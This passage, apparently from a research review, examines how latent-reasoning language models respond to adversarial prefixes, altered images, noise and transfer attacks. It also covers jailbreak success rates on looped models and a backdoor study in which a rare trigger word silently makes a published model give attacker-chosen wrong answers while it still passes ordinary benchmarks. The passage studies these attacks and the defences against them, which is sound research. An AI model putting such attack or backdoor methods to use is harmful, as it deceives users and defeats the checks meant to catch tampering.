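| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Explicit | 42% → 8.7% | 72.7% → 10.9% | 56% → 18.3% |
| LVR | Latent | 72% → 0.3% | 70.7% → 3.3% | 62% → 11.3% |
| Monet | Latent | 70% → 3.3% | 68.7% → 3.8% | 59% → 8.7% |
| SkiLa | Latent | 73% → 6.3% | 68.7% → 1.8% | 55% → 5.0% |

Under attack, all three latent models scored lower than Qwen on every benchmark, but Qwen also lost most of its accuracy. On V\*, Qwen answered only about two more questions in 100 correctly than SkiLa. The latent models' scores fell much further than Qwen's on that benchmark, partly because they started higher. Qwen kept 21% of its starting accuracy, SkiLa 9% and LVR less than 1%.

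Chen and colleagues suggest that Qwen does better because it can reconsider a misleading first impression while writing out its reasoning. If so, the reasoning doesn't help often. In these tests, written reasoning is associated with a large advantage against altered text but only a small one against altered images.

### The same models against plain sentences

Nearly all of the 30 fixed sentences in the black-box test are true, though "A plant has 46 chromosomes" is false for most plants. None should change an answer, though "An hour has 60 minutes" might help with a problem about hours.

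The table below shows the share of its original accuracy that each model retained. The black-box columns give the average over the 30 sentences. The white-box columns give accuracy after the five-token attack divided by accuracy without it.

| Model | GSM8K, black-box | GSM8K, white-box | SVAMP, black-box | SVAMP, white-box | MultiArith, black-box | MultiArith, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
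| Llama (explicit) | 73% | 62% | 78% | 64% | 82% | 70% |
| DeepSeek (explicit) | 86% | 79% | 88% | 81% | 97% | 97% |
| CODI | 64% | 7% | 62% | 3% | 73% | 7% |
| SIM-CoT | 40% | 2% | 28% | 5% | 44% | 1% |
| PCCoT | 44% | 2% | 41% | 1% | 51% | 4% |
| CoLaR | 32% | 1% | 47% | 0% | 59% | 1% |
| RoT | 47% | 17% | 72% | 23% | 55% | 6% |

The white-box figures should be lower, because that attacker gets up to 1,200 attempts at each question, while the black-box figures are for a single attempt. But the difference was much larger for the latent models, which retained between 23 and 66 percentage points less under the white-box attack than under the black-box one, compared with at most 15 points less for the explicit models.

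On GSM8K, CODI's retained accuracy is 9 points below Llama's in the black-box test and 55 points below it in the white-box test. Judged by the black-box test alone, CODI looks slightly less robust than Llama, the model it is built on, but it appears to have almost no robustness if only the white-box test is considered.

CODI may still be the better choice for a user whose questions sometimes contain stray facts, because it starts from a higher score. It answers 56% of GSM8K questions correctly and keeps 64% of those correct answers under attack, which leaves about 36% of all questions, compared with about 30% for Llama. CODI also leads on MultiArith, 72% to 50%, but Llama leads on SVAMP, 46% to 38%. These estimates don't count questions that a model got wrong at first but right after a sentence was added.

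The black-box results show that the white-box attack does more damage to latent models at least partly because the models themselves are less robust. The white-box results alone can't establish this, since a gradient search might work better on latent models even if explicit models had just as many weaknesses. The black-box attack uses fixed sentences and no search, and the latent models still did worse. CoLaR retained 32% of its correct answers on GSM8K, compared with 86% for DeepSeek.

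The fixed sentences can't show how much of the extra white-box damage comes from the gradient. On images, a search guided only by answer probabilities did far less damage than PGD, but Chen and colleagues didn't report a similar search on text.

### Why numbers do so much damage

The prefixes that GCG found for the latent models often contain numbers. On GSM8K, 70.06% of CODI's five-token prefixes contained a number, compared with 0.93% of Llama's. CODI is built on Llama, so both searches could choose from essentially the same tokens. On SVAMP, the share for latent models ranged from 40% for CoLaR to 92% for RoT, compared with 1.8% for Llama.

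Chen and colleagues then repeated the attack on CODI with no numbers allowed in the prefix. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 56% to 26%, whereas it had fallen to 7.8% when the search could use any token. Access to numbers therefore accounts for about 18 of the 48 points that CODI lost in the unrestricted attack.

Even when the search could not use numbers, CODI was more fragile than Llama. It retained 46% of its accuracy, whereas Llama retained 74% under an unrestricted three-token attack. Fewer than 2% of Llama's prefixes in that attack contained a number, so both searches relied almost entirely on prefixes without numbers. Sensitivity to numbers therefore explains only part of the difference between the models.

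Llama's low share of numbers could mean that numbers don't mislead it much, or that its gradient is too poor a guide for finding the harmful ones. The black-box results favour the first explanation. The two explicit models lost accuracy at about the same rate with the number sentences as with random tokens, while the latent models lost it faster with the number sentences.

One example suggests that numerical prefixes cause errors because the model treats the attacker's number as part of the problem. In a problem about Nancy's library fines, CODI's first latent token normally decodes to the subtotal, "4". A prefix without numbers changed the decoded tokens very little, but with a numerical prefix, the three most likely tokens at that position were "467", "466" and "477".

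Training might explain this. School maths problems rarely include unnecessary numbers, so a small model trained mainly on such problems could learn to use every number it finds. An explicit model with the same training might then be just as easy to distract, and the cause would be the training data rather than latent reasoning. The two explicit baselines, Llama and DeepSeek, are general-purpose models, so comparing against them can't show which explanation is right.

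The numbers rarely changed the problem. For CODI on GSM8K, the language model that checked the prefixes flagged only one of 168 three-token prefixes. Counting that question as correct would raise CODI's accuracy under attack from 7.8% to 8.1%.

### Small errors in a continuous chain

Most other studies of robustness in latent models use random noise rather than an attacker who searches for failures. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Zou, Xiong and Liu, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect latent models to be fragile. When an explicit model picks a token, it discards any small error in its hidden state. If the state leans slightly away from "4" but "4" is still the most likely token, the model writes exactly "4", and the next step starts without the error. A latent model passes its whole hidden state, including the error, to the next step.

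Zou and colleagues calculate how such errors build up over $M$ latent steps:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|E_M\|^2\big] = \frac{1-L^{2M}}{1-L^2}\, d\sigma^2$$

Here $E_M$ is the error after the last step, $d$ is the number of entries in the vector, $\sigma$ is the size of the random noise added to each entry at each step, and $L$ is the factor by which a step stretches a difference between two vectors. With six steps, the expected squared error is about 3.8 times what a single step adds if $L = 0.9$, and 103 times if $L = 1.5$. For a real network, the formula is better read as an upper limit, because $L$ is the most a step can stretch a difference and most differences stretch less.

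Zou and colleagues then added noise to the hidden states of two small GPT-2 models, one explicit and one latent, on GSM8K. The explicit model's accuracy held until the noise reached a threshold, then dropped sharply, while the latent model's accuracy began to fall at the smallest amount of noise. The latent model was much steadier on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles. They think this is because many slightly different vectors can lead to the right answer to a puzzle, while arithmetic needs an exact value.

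*Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) reports that in versions of CODI and Coconut, low and moderate levels of noise in the vectors for the question moved the latent tokens further on problems the model got wrong than on those it got right.

This theory applies less well to an attacker's prefix than to random noise. Choosing a token clears an error from the hidden state, but the prefix stays in the input, where the model reads it again at every step. An attacker can also aim for a change large enough to alter a token, so that the explicit model writes a wrong number. In tests by Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues, small explicit models rarely recovered from a false step.

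The theory also understates how reliable latent arithmetic can be. Zou and colleagues use it to explain why Coconut scores 34.1% on GSM8K, compared with 42.9% for a written chain. But CODI, on the same GPT-2 base, came within half a percentage point of its own written-chain baseline.

### Evidence that latent reasoning can be robust

In *CoLT* (2026), Hu and colleagues found the opposite pattern with ordinary noise. CoLT trains Qwen3-VL-8B, a larger model than any Chen and colleagues attacked, to reason about images in three latent tokens. Hu's team blurred the images, covered parts of them, misspelled words and deleted key information from the questions. Depending on the type and amount of noise, accuracy fell by 2.8% to 9.0% with CoLT, 5.0% to 13.8% with written reasoning and 7.2% to 19.0% with no reasoning.

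Hu and colleagues argue that a written chain of thought carries an early mistake forward from token to token, while a continuous vector spreads information over many dimensions and so degrades more gradually. This seems to contradict Zou and colleagues, but both could be right, because choosing a token removes an error too small to change the choice, while a larger error changes the token and stays in the chain.

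CoLT's results don't show how it would do against an attacker. Hu and colleagues didn't run a gradient attack, and random blur and typos rarely hit a model's worst weaknesses. Some of their changes to the inputs may alter the right answer or make it impossible to find. A model that still answers correctly after losing 20% of the question's tokens, including key information, may be guessing well rather than reasoning robustly.

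Written reasoning doesn't always help with typos either. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) tests GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning off and set to high. Under simulated keyboard errors, accuracy fell by 14.7 percentage points on average with reasoning on, about 1.6 times the fall with it off. The paper suggests that a long chain of reasoning carried early misreadings forward instead of correcting them. This weakens the idea that writing out more steps reliably protects a model, though GPT-5.4 with reasoning off isn't a latent reasoning model in the sense that CODI is.

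Some latent models also tolerate heavy noise in their latent tokens. In *Latent Reasoning with Normalizing Flows* (2026), strong noise reduced the latent chain's cosine similarity to the original from 1.0 to 0.116, but the model's score on the HumanEval programming tasks fell only from 86.0% to 83.6%. The share of programs that matched the original text exactly fell from 97% to 28%.

One possible reason for such stability is that the model hardly uses its latent tokens. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) argues this about Coconut, which solved about 34% of GSM8K problems normally and still solved around 20% when noise disrupted its latent steps, so it must have been solving many of them without relying on those steps. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that Coconut's answers depended much less on its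 latent tokens than an explicit model's answers did on its written steps. Such a model can withstand noise in its latent tokens and still fail when an attacker changes the question.

### Looped models

Looped language models are another kind of latent reasoning model. They pass their hidden states through the same block of layers several times before choosing each token, so the extra computation happens within a token instead of in separate latent tokens. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) tested eight such models with up to 3.5 billion parameters.

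The models fall into two groups. In a carry loop, the prompt enters once and afterwards exists only in the state $h_t$ that the loop passes on. In a re-read loop, the model receives an encoded copy of the prompt, $q$, on every pass:

$$h_{t+1} = f(h_t) \quad \text{(carry)} \qquad\qquad h_{t+1} = f(h_t,\, q) \quad \text{(re-read)}$$

Olszowiec and colleagues added random noise to the starting state at the last position of the prompt. The Ouro models, which use carry loops, gave intact answers when the noise was as large as the state. When it was twice as large, they wrote fluent text but often misread the request. When it was four times as large, every carry-loop model produced broken text or fluent text about something else, such as an unrelated maths problem. The three re-read models were largely unaffected by noise 50 times the size of the state.

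The number of passes made no obvious difference. LoopUS, a carry-loop model that runs 20 passes and smooths its state between them, was as fragile as the Ouro models. Parcae, a re-read model with eight passes, was as robust as the other re-read models. The re-read models have an advantage in this test because they normally start from random noise and have learned to reach the same answer from any starting point.

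Rereading the prompt defends well against noise in the hidden state, but it shouldn't help against an attack in the prompt, because the model rereads the attack too. CODI can also look back at the question at every latent step, but a five-token prefix still removed nearly all its accuracy.

Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another*, ran optimised attacks on two Ouro models. The attacks, which included GCG and the black-box method PAIR, aimed to elicit harmful replies rather than wrong answers. On the 1.4-billion-parameter model, GCG succeeded 74% of the time and PAIR 61%. On the 2.6-billion-parameter model, GCG succeeded 82% of the time and PAIR 86%.

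Access to gradients therefore gave the attacker a modest advantage on one looped model and none on the other, even though the loops are differentiable. The gap between white-box and black-box results was much larger for CODI. The attacks' different goals may explain some of this, since steering a model towards a harmful reply is unlike changing the result of a calculation. But PAIR also adapts to its target, whereas the 30 fixed sentences used on CODI do not, so an adaptive black-box attacker might do far more damage to CODI than those sentences did.

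## What attacks do to the latent states

A short prefix can eliminate nearly all of a latent model's accuracy, but the drop doesn't show whether the prefix changes the answer through the latent tokens or directly. The difference matters for fixing the model, because stabilizing the latent tokens helps only if the answer depends on them.

Chen and colleagues measured how much an attack changes the latent tokens. They also moved latent tokens between clean and attacked questions to see whether the answers changed accordingly.

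### How far the latent tokens move

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction:

$$\cos(h, h') = \frac{h \cdot h'}{\|h\|\,\|h'\|}$$

The cosine similarity between $h$, from the original question, and $h'$, from the attacked one, is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The result means little without a baseline, because some models produce similar latent tokens for every question. Chen and colleagues therefore also measured the average similarity between the latent tokens of different questions.

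The table gives their results for GSM8K. The last column, calculated from the others, is the loss of similarity under the white-box attack as a share of the loss from switching to a different question.

| Model | White-box prefix | Black-box sentence | Different question | Relative shift, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODI | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 33% |
| SIM-CoT | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 43% |
| PCCoT | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 49% |
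| CoLaR | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 30% |
| RoT | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 40% |

Relative to how much each model's latent tokens differ between questions, the attack moved RoT's tokens further than CODI's or CoLaR's. RoT seems the most stable if you look only at the first column, but its tokens barely differ between questions even without an attack.

How far an attack moves the latent tokens is also a poor guide to how many errors it causes. On GSM8K, the plain sentences moved the latent tokens further than the white-box prefixes did in all five models, although the white-box prefixes caused far more errors. The same was true of 13 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. This is probably because a gradient search looks for the most harmful direction, while a sentence about the days in April moves the latent tokens in no particular direction.

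A small change to a latent state can change the model's answer if it occurs in the right place. Suppose a vector has 1,000 entries of equal magnitude and the answer depends on the sign of just one. Reversing that sign changes the answer, but the new vector still has a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the original.

In the visual models, attacks hardly changed the latent tokens. The similarity between Monet's latent tokens on V\* was 0.990 under attack and 0.953 between different questions. For SkiLa on MMVP, it was 0.978 under attack and 0.980 between questions, so an attack changed the latent tokens about as much as a different question did. Latent tokens this uniform can't contain much information about the question.

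### Four combinations of question and reasoning

To test whether the latent tokens affect the answer, Chen and colleagues swapped them. Take the library problem and call it $q$, and call the same problem with a harmful prefix $q'$. CODI produces latent tokens $r$ for $q$ and $r'$ for $q'$. The tester saves both sets, runs the model again on either question with either set in place, and lets it write an answer. Of 300 GSM8K questions, CODI answered this many correctly:

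| | Clean latent tokens $r$ | Attacked latent tokens $r'$ |
|---|---|---|
| Clean question $q$ | 168 | 99 |
| Attacked question $q'$ | 77 | 8 |

CODI lost 69 correct answers with the clean question and the attacked latent tokens, which is the attack's indirect effect through those tokens. It lost 91 with the attacked question and the clean latent tokens, which is the direct effect. It lost 160 under the full attack, the sum of the two. CODI's latent steps are therefore a weak point, but repairing them alone would leave more than half of the losses.

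The other models divide differently. The explicit model in this table is Qwen3-0.6B, which Chen and colleagues chose because its written chain is easy to extract and replace.

| Model | No attack | Attacked reasoning only | Attacked question only | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B (explicit) | 70.7% | 35.3% | 70.3% | 32.3% |
| CODI | 56.0% | 33.0% | 25.7% | 2.7% |
| SIM-CoT | 42.7% | 10.7% | 23.7% | 0.7% |
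| PCCoT | 48.3% | 25.0% | 30.3% | 0.3% |
| CoLaR | 27.3% | 1.0% | 25.3% | 0.0% |
| RoT | 24.3% | 23.7% | 1.0% | 0.7% |

CoLaR's answers depend almost entirely on its latent tokens. Swapping in attacked latent tokens ruins its answers to clean questions, and swapping in clean ones restores nearly all its answers to attacked questions. RoT's answers depend on the question instead, and attacked latent tokens make almost no difference. Measuring only the similarity between clean and attacked latent tokens would have been misleading for both models, since the attack moved CoLaR's the least in relative terms.

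In PCCoT, the attacked reasoning alone caused a drop of 23 percentage points and the attacked question alone a drop of 18, but together they caused a drop of 48. When only one is attacked, the other seems to make up for part of the damage.

Qwen3 recovered fully when it got its clean chain back, but a written chain usually contains the answer, so the model only has to copy it. An explicit model will therefore nearly always seem to depend on its reasoning in this test.

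The results also depend on the attack, which searches for any prefix that makes the final answer wrong, whether or not the prefix acts through the latent tokens. In RoT, the search may have found an easy way to change the answer directly. An attack designed to act only through RoT's latent tokens might still do some harm.

### Visual models that ignore their latent tokens

Chen and colleagues repeated the swaps on the visual models and also set every latent token to zero. On clean V\* questions, LVR scored 72% with its own latent tokens, with attacked ones and with zeros. On attacked pictures, it scored 0% with all three. SkiLa scored 73% on clean pictures and 5% on attacked ones, regardless of which latent tokens it had.

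Monet depended slightly on its latent tokens. Replacing these tokens with zeros lowered its accuracy on V\* from 70% to 62% on clean pictures but raised it from 2% to 8% on attacked ones. Across all three benchmarks, replacing clean latent tokens with attacked ones never lowered a visual model's accuracy by more than five points.

Chen and colleagues suggest that these models settle on an answer before latent reasoning begins and that the latent steps don't revise it. Their image attack targets the point where the model settles on its answer, so it didn't need to disturb the latent tokens. If this is right, the error comes from the attack exploiting the image and language processing that the latent models inherited from Qwen2.5-VL, rather than from the latent steps.

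Replacing the written reasoning made more difference. On attacked pictures from MMStar, Qwen2.5-VL scored 18% with the reasoning it wrote for them and 52% with the reasoning it had written for the clean pictures. On V\*, the same replacement raised its score from 8% to 25%, still well below the 42% it scored without an attack.

Other teams have found the same weak link between latent tokens and answers without attacking the input. In *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) replaced Monet's latent tokens with one identical vector. Monet's accuracy went from 82.7% to 83.3% on V\* and from 71.1% to 70.1% on HR-Bench-4K, a test with high-resolution images. They also wrote 30 questions about the parts of the pictures that the latent tokens were supposed to represent. Monet answered 76.7% correctly when given the picture, but did worse than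 models guessing from the text alone when given the latent tokens but not the picture.

For comparison, Li and colleagues trained a model called CapImagine to describe in words what Monet is meant to represent in latent tokens. When they changed its descriptions, its accuracy on V\* fell from 85.9% to 22.5%. However, they had another language model rewrite the descriptions to lead to a wrong conclusion, whereas the vector they gave Monet didn't favour any answer. Replacing CapImagine's text with an irrelevant description would have been a fairer comparison.

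Li and colleagues also show that relying on a single intervention can mislead. Mirage, another visual model, scored 77.0% on a route-planning test. Replacing its latent tokens with random noise lowered the score only to 76.2%, but setting them close to zero lowered it to 35.5%, because the model began to repeat itself. A tester who had tried only near-zero values would have concluded that Mirage relied heavily on its latent tokens.

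Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, guarded against this by trying four replacements: zeros, noise, latent tokens made from an unrelated picture, and no latent tokens at all. Results from an early version of Monet show why one replacement would not have been enough. On GQA, a set of questions that take several steps to answer, its accuracy fell from 70.2% to 33.8% with zeros but only to 69.8% with latent tokens from an unrelated picture. The model needed latent tokens that resembled its usual ones, but their content hardly affected its accuracy.

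The tests covered six versions of four models on three benchmarks. In each of the 18 combinations, at least one replacement for the model's own latent tokens did not significantly reduce its performance.

Viveiros and colleagues attribute models' weak reliance on latent tokens to the training data. The tokens usually represent a crop of a picture that is already in the model's input, so the model gains little from using them. When they hid that part of the picture during training, their model learned to rely on the latent tokens. It then scored 75% with ideal latent tokens, computed from the hidden part, and about 60% with uninformative ones.

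Better training data might therefore make latent visual reasoning useful, and Li and colleagues likewise stress that "not yet" is not a rejection of the approach. But when a model depends on its latent tokens, an attacker has another way to change its answer, as with CoLaR.

### Resisting tampering is not the same as robustness

Some text models also leave much of the information in their latent tokens unused. Zhang and colleagues trained four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to reason in Coconut's style with five latent tokens. To try to steer the models, they trained a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of a vector's entries, to recognise a trait such as a cheerful persona in the hidden states. They then changed those states by the smallest amount that would make the probe detect the trait.

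In Llama 3 8B, steering the written chain raised the share of cheerful replies from 26% to 100%, while steering the latent tokens raised it only from 3% to 3.75%. The other three models showed the same pattern. A similar experiment with harmful requests gave less clear results, because in two of the four models steering the written chain rarely worked either.

Zhang and colleagues also swapped reasoning between unrelated questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Llama 3's accuracy fell from 62.8% to 43.4% when it received another question's written chain, but went from 60.9% to 61.0% when it received another question's latent tokens.

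The latent swap changed 17.9% of the answers, but the model must have gained about as many correct answers as it lost, so accuracy doesn't reflect the full effect. The latent tokens influenced the answers without making them more accurate. With written chains, 52.8% of the answers changed.

The choice of test may have made the latent tokens look less useful than they are. Zhang and colleagues trained the models on ProntoQA, a set of true-or-false logic problems, but swapped the tokens on general knowledge questions. Latent steps learned for logic may help little on those questions, a limitation that Viveiros and colleagues also point out.

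A model whose answers barely depend on its latent tokens can withstand tampering with them and still be vulnerable to ordinary attackers, who change the input instead. In LVR, an extreme case, setting the latent tokens to zero has no effect, but an almost invisible change to the picture lowers accuracy on V\* to 0%.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar weakness in text when they tested for shortcuts, which are superficial cues that happen to predict the right answer. They trained Llama 3 in Coconut's style on MMLU questions in which they had moved about 75% of the correct answers to option C. Afterwards, about 70% of the model's wrong answers were C, compared with roughly 30% after training on the original questions.

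They then trained a model on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and preceded each training question with a passage that hinted at the right answer without stating it. This model answered nearly 100% of test questions correctly when the passage supported the right answer, 13% when there was no passage, and almost none when the passage supported a wrong answer. A model trained without the passages scored slightly above 60% in all three cases. Anyone able to add a passage to the question could therefore control most of the first model's answers.

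Zhang and colleagues think latent reasoning encourages such shortcuts. After the first round of training, when the model still reasoned in words, about 20% of its answers followed the misleading passage. From the second round on, when latent tokens had replaced some of the words, nearly all did. But the second round also gave the model more training on the biased data. Separating the two causes would require training a model on the same data for just as long, but with all its reasoning in words.

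### What similarity and swapping cannot show

Other experiments have found latent tokens that clearly affect the answer. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) used short sequential problems that required the model to carry an intermediate result to the final step. The researchers paired problems that differed in that result and copied the model's internal state from one to the other, one position at a time. Copying it at the first latent step changed 97.5% of the answers, and 80.1% switched to the other problem's answer. By the fifth step, only 0.5% did. Swapping states only at the late steps would therefore have made the latent tokens look like placeholders.

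*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) likewise reports that removing early latent vectors sharply reduces performance. The type of task also seems to matter. Viveiros and colleagues cite work by Dilgren and Wiegreffe, which found that latent tokens could often be removed without harm in logic problems but mattered more in maths problems. This fits the results of Chen and colleagues, whose text models all solve maths problems and mostly depend on their latent tokens.

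Swapping can also understate how much the latent tokens matter. If a tester replaces only the vector that enters the model at each latent step, the model still attends to the question while processing that vector. Some information from the question therefore enters the later calculations and, if the question is unaltered, can partly repair the attacked reasoning.

The opposite error is also possible. A swap pairs a question with reasoning in a way the model has never encountered, and the model may fail because the combination is unfamiliar. Mirage's collapse with near-zero latent tokens probably had a similar cause.

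Neither test shows what the latent tokens mean or how the model uses them, and Chen and colleagues describe both as diagnostic tools. The similarity test shows that a vector changed, and the swapping test shows whether the answer changed as a result. To find which part of the vector mattered, a tester would have to change one component at a time, such as the direction that represents the subtotal in the library problem.

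### An attacker who controls the training

Someone who controls a model's training can build in a weakness instead of searching for a harmful prefix. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (Parekh, 2026) studies an attacker who publishes a latent reasoning model with a backdoor. The model behaves normally unless the question contains a particular rare word, the trigger, in which case it gives the wrong answer the attacker chose. A user who downloads the model sees only questions and answers.

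In a SIM-CoT model with one billion parameters, the backdoor trigger caused wrong answers to 100% of the GSM8K questions that the model otherwise answered correctly. In a model with three billion, the figure was 99.7%. Accuracy without the trigger stayed at about its normal level, 34% and 50.5% respectively, so an ordinary benchmark would not have revealed the backdoor. The trigger also worked on other maths datasets. On SVAMP, it caused wrong answers to 94.4% of the questions that the smaller model normally got right.

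Five defences failed to stop a similar backdoor in a small Coconut model. Further training on 9,000 clean examples also left the attack at least 99% effective, unless the learning rate was unusually high.

These figures aren't comparable with the results of a white-box prefix search, because the backdoor attacker can change the weights and needs only one word for every question.

Parekh found that a linear probe could detect the backdoor from the latent tokens. Trained on labelled examples with and without the trigger, the probe separated them perfectly or almost perfectly in every model tested. Parekh also proved that an effective backdoor must leave a trace of this kind. The proof guarantees only that some triggered input can be told apart from some clean one, not the near-perfect separation seen in the experiments.

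The probe is hard to use in practice because the defender needs access to the hidden states and examples that contain the trigger, and a defender with such examples already knows what to look for. A defender who has the weights but not the trigger can still compare the weights with those of the original model, if it is available.

Parekh reports that three methods that didn't use triggered examples failed on the larger model, scoring 0.47, 0.086 and 0.001 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score of 0.001 means that the method ranked nearly every triggered input as less suspicious than the clean ones. A defender could have caught almost all of them by reversing the ranking, but without triggered examples it would be hard to know that it needed reversing.

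On the logic puzzles in ProsQA, Parekh converted each latent vector into its highest-scoring answer. Every vector gave the correct answer, even though the model's final answer was always wrong. Inspecting the latent tokens one at a time, as Chen and colleagues did for the library problem, would have revealed nothing unusual.

Parekh concludes that the harmful information lies in the relationships between the vectors. The trigger may instead act directly on the answer, since it remains in the question while the model writes its reply. The swap test could distinguish the two explanations. If latent tokens from a triggered question produced the wrong answer when paired with a clean question, the backdoor would have to work through the latent reasoning.

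## What carries over from one level of access to another

An attacker who doesn't have a model's weights but can see its output probabilities or chain of reasoning may still get some of the benefit of having the weights. An attacker who sees only answers can build the attack on an open model, known as a substitute, and then try it on the closed one. Researchers call this a transfer attack. If transfer attacks work well, a white-box test of an open model is also evidence about closed models.

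### Searching with output probabilities

Chen and colleagues came closest to a fair comparison between an attacker with access to gradients and one with access only to probabilities. They attacked the latent model LVR on 150 picture questions from MMVP. The attacker with only probabilities used hill climbing, which meant changing the image repeatedly and keeping each change that made the right answer less likely.

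| Attack on LVR | What the attacker learns from each attempt | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 70.66% |
| 50 random noise patterns | Whether the answer is right | 58.67% |
| Hill climbing, 50 queries | Answer probabilities | 57.33% |
| Hill climbing, 300 queries | Answer probabilities | 49.33% |
| PGD, up to 50 rounds | The gradient | 3.33% |

After 50 queries, hill climbing had broken only two more questions than random noise. After 300, it had broken 32 of the 106 questions that LVR originally got right. Random noise broke 18 questions with 50 patterns and would break at least as many with 300, so seeing the probabilities can account for at most 14 of the 32.

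PGD's advantage doesn't come from extra computation. Each round takes a forward and a backward pass, which together cost about as much as three queries, so 50 rounds cost roughly as much as 150 queries. The difference is in how much the attacker learns. An MMVP image has 150,528 colour values, and the gradient shows which way to move every one of them. Suppose, as before, that all the values matter equally and their effects add up. An attacker who tries $k$ random changes to an image with $d$ values can then achieve at most about this share of the gradient's effect:

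$$\sqrt{k/d}$$

With 300 queries, that is about 4%. Reaching half the gradient's effect would take around 38,000 queries.

The two attacks still differ in other ways. PGD pushes towards one chosen wrong answer at a point just before latent reasoning starts, while hill climbing only tries to make the right answer less likely. The PGD figure also averages three runs. Most importantly, hill climbing is a simple method, and a search that moved blocks of 16 by 16 pixels together might do much better because it would adjust only 588 values, though it would miss finer patterns. The experiment covers one model and one benchmark, so it mainly shows that this search is weak.

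With text, the gap could be much smaller, because GCG uses the gradient only to shortlist tokens.

### Altered images on related models

Chen and colleagues also tested whether images altered to fool one latent visual model would fool the others. The table gives accuracy on the questions that all three models answered correctly without an attack. Judging from the percentages, there were 63 such questions from V\*, 76 from MMVP and 40 from MMStar.

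| Images altered to fool | Tested on | V\* | MMVP | MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LVR | Monet | 1.59% | 96.05% | 52.50% |
| LVR | SkiLa | 7.94% | 31.58% | 37.50% |
| Monet | LVR | 38.10% | 97.37% | 47.50% |
| Monet | SkiLa | 33.33% | 94.74% | 55.00% |
| SkiLa | LVR | 6.35% | 17.11% | 30.00% |
| SkiLa | Monet | 0.00% | 97.37% | 42.50% |

Images altered to fool SkiLa made Monet fail every V\* question, but on MMVP they did no more harm than random noise, which on average leaves Monet with 95.50% of its correct answers. All three models are built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so a shared base model doesn't guarantee that an attack on one model will work on another.

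Chen and colleagues suggest that image size may contribute. V\* images average 1,125 by 773 pixels and MMVP images are 224 by 224, so the attacker has about 17 times as many values to change on V\*. MMStar falls between them in image size and in how well the attack transfers. But size can't explain the pattern within MMVP, where the attack transfers between LVR and SkiLa but not between either of them and Monet. Monet must differ from the other two in some way that affects transfer on small images.

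The attack also wasn't designed to transfer. It stops as soon as the source model gives a wrong answer, so the final image may only just fool that model, and could fail on another model that differs slightly.

### Altered images on closed models

In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) used five open image encoders, the networks that turn a picture into vectors, to build an attack on closed models. They altered images so that a model would describe a different picture, which they chose in advance.

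In each of the attack's 300 rounds, the attacker makes several copies of the image with different brightness and colour balance, then measures how closely their vectors match those of the chosen picture, both overall and region by region. The attacker then uses the gradient to change the pixels so that the vectors move closer. An image that matches on five encoders and under varied lighting is less likely to depend on a quirk of any one encoder.

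In August 2026, Jia and colleagues tried 1,000 of these images on each of five recent closed models. The attack succeeded 55.7% of the time on GPT-5.6 Luna, 59.6% on GPT-5.6 Terra, 61.4% on GPT-5.6 Sol, 75.6% on Claude Opus 5 and 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash. It averaged 66.7% across the five models, compared with 45.2% for the best earlier attack. On six slightly older closed models, average success ranged from 0.1% for the weakest of eight attacks to 75.0% for the new one. A transfer attack may therefore fail because the attack is weak, not because the model is robust.

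The models only had to describe a picture in up to 25 words, so these figures don't measure reasoning accuracy. The attacker could change each colour value by up to 16, four times the limit that Chen and colleagues set. The test for success was also lenient. GPT-4o compared the model's descriptions of the altered and chosen pictures, and a similarity score of 0.5 out of 1 was enough.

*Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) includes results with a stricter threshold of 0.8. At that threshold, the paper's own attack succeeded 17.7% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 30.7% on Claude 4.7. M-Attack, an older method, succeeded 2.1% of the time on GPT-5.4, compared with 21.9% in the tests by Jia and colleagues. The stricter threshold probably explains much of this gap, though the two studies may differ in other ways.

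Reasoning doesn't seem to offer much protection against these images. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports that turning on reasoning in GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash barely changed the attack's success rate. The paper attributes this to the attack corrupting what the model sees before it starts to reason, much as McDonald and colleagues found with the picture of the weevil. For images, then, a white-box attack on open encoders is useful evidence about closed models.

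### Optimised text on other models

Gradient searches for text have a much worse record of transferring. The 2023 paper that introduced GCG presented its strings, which were meant to elicit harmful replies, as transferable from one model to another. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) tested such strings on 13 open models and found that they transferred inconsistently. Strings built on Llama2-7B-Chat didn't work on Llama2-13B-Chat, or vice versa.

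Part of the reason was that the search often failed on the source model too. Three strings built on Llama2-13B-Chat raised that model's rate of harmful replies by an average of only four percentage points. Meade and colleagues also found that strings worked on the closed model GPT-3.5-Turbo but had little effect on GPT-4. The researchers were reluctant to draw conclusions from closed models, because a developer may have patched a model against known strings or added filters.

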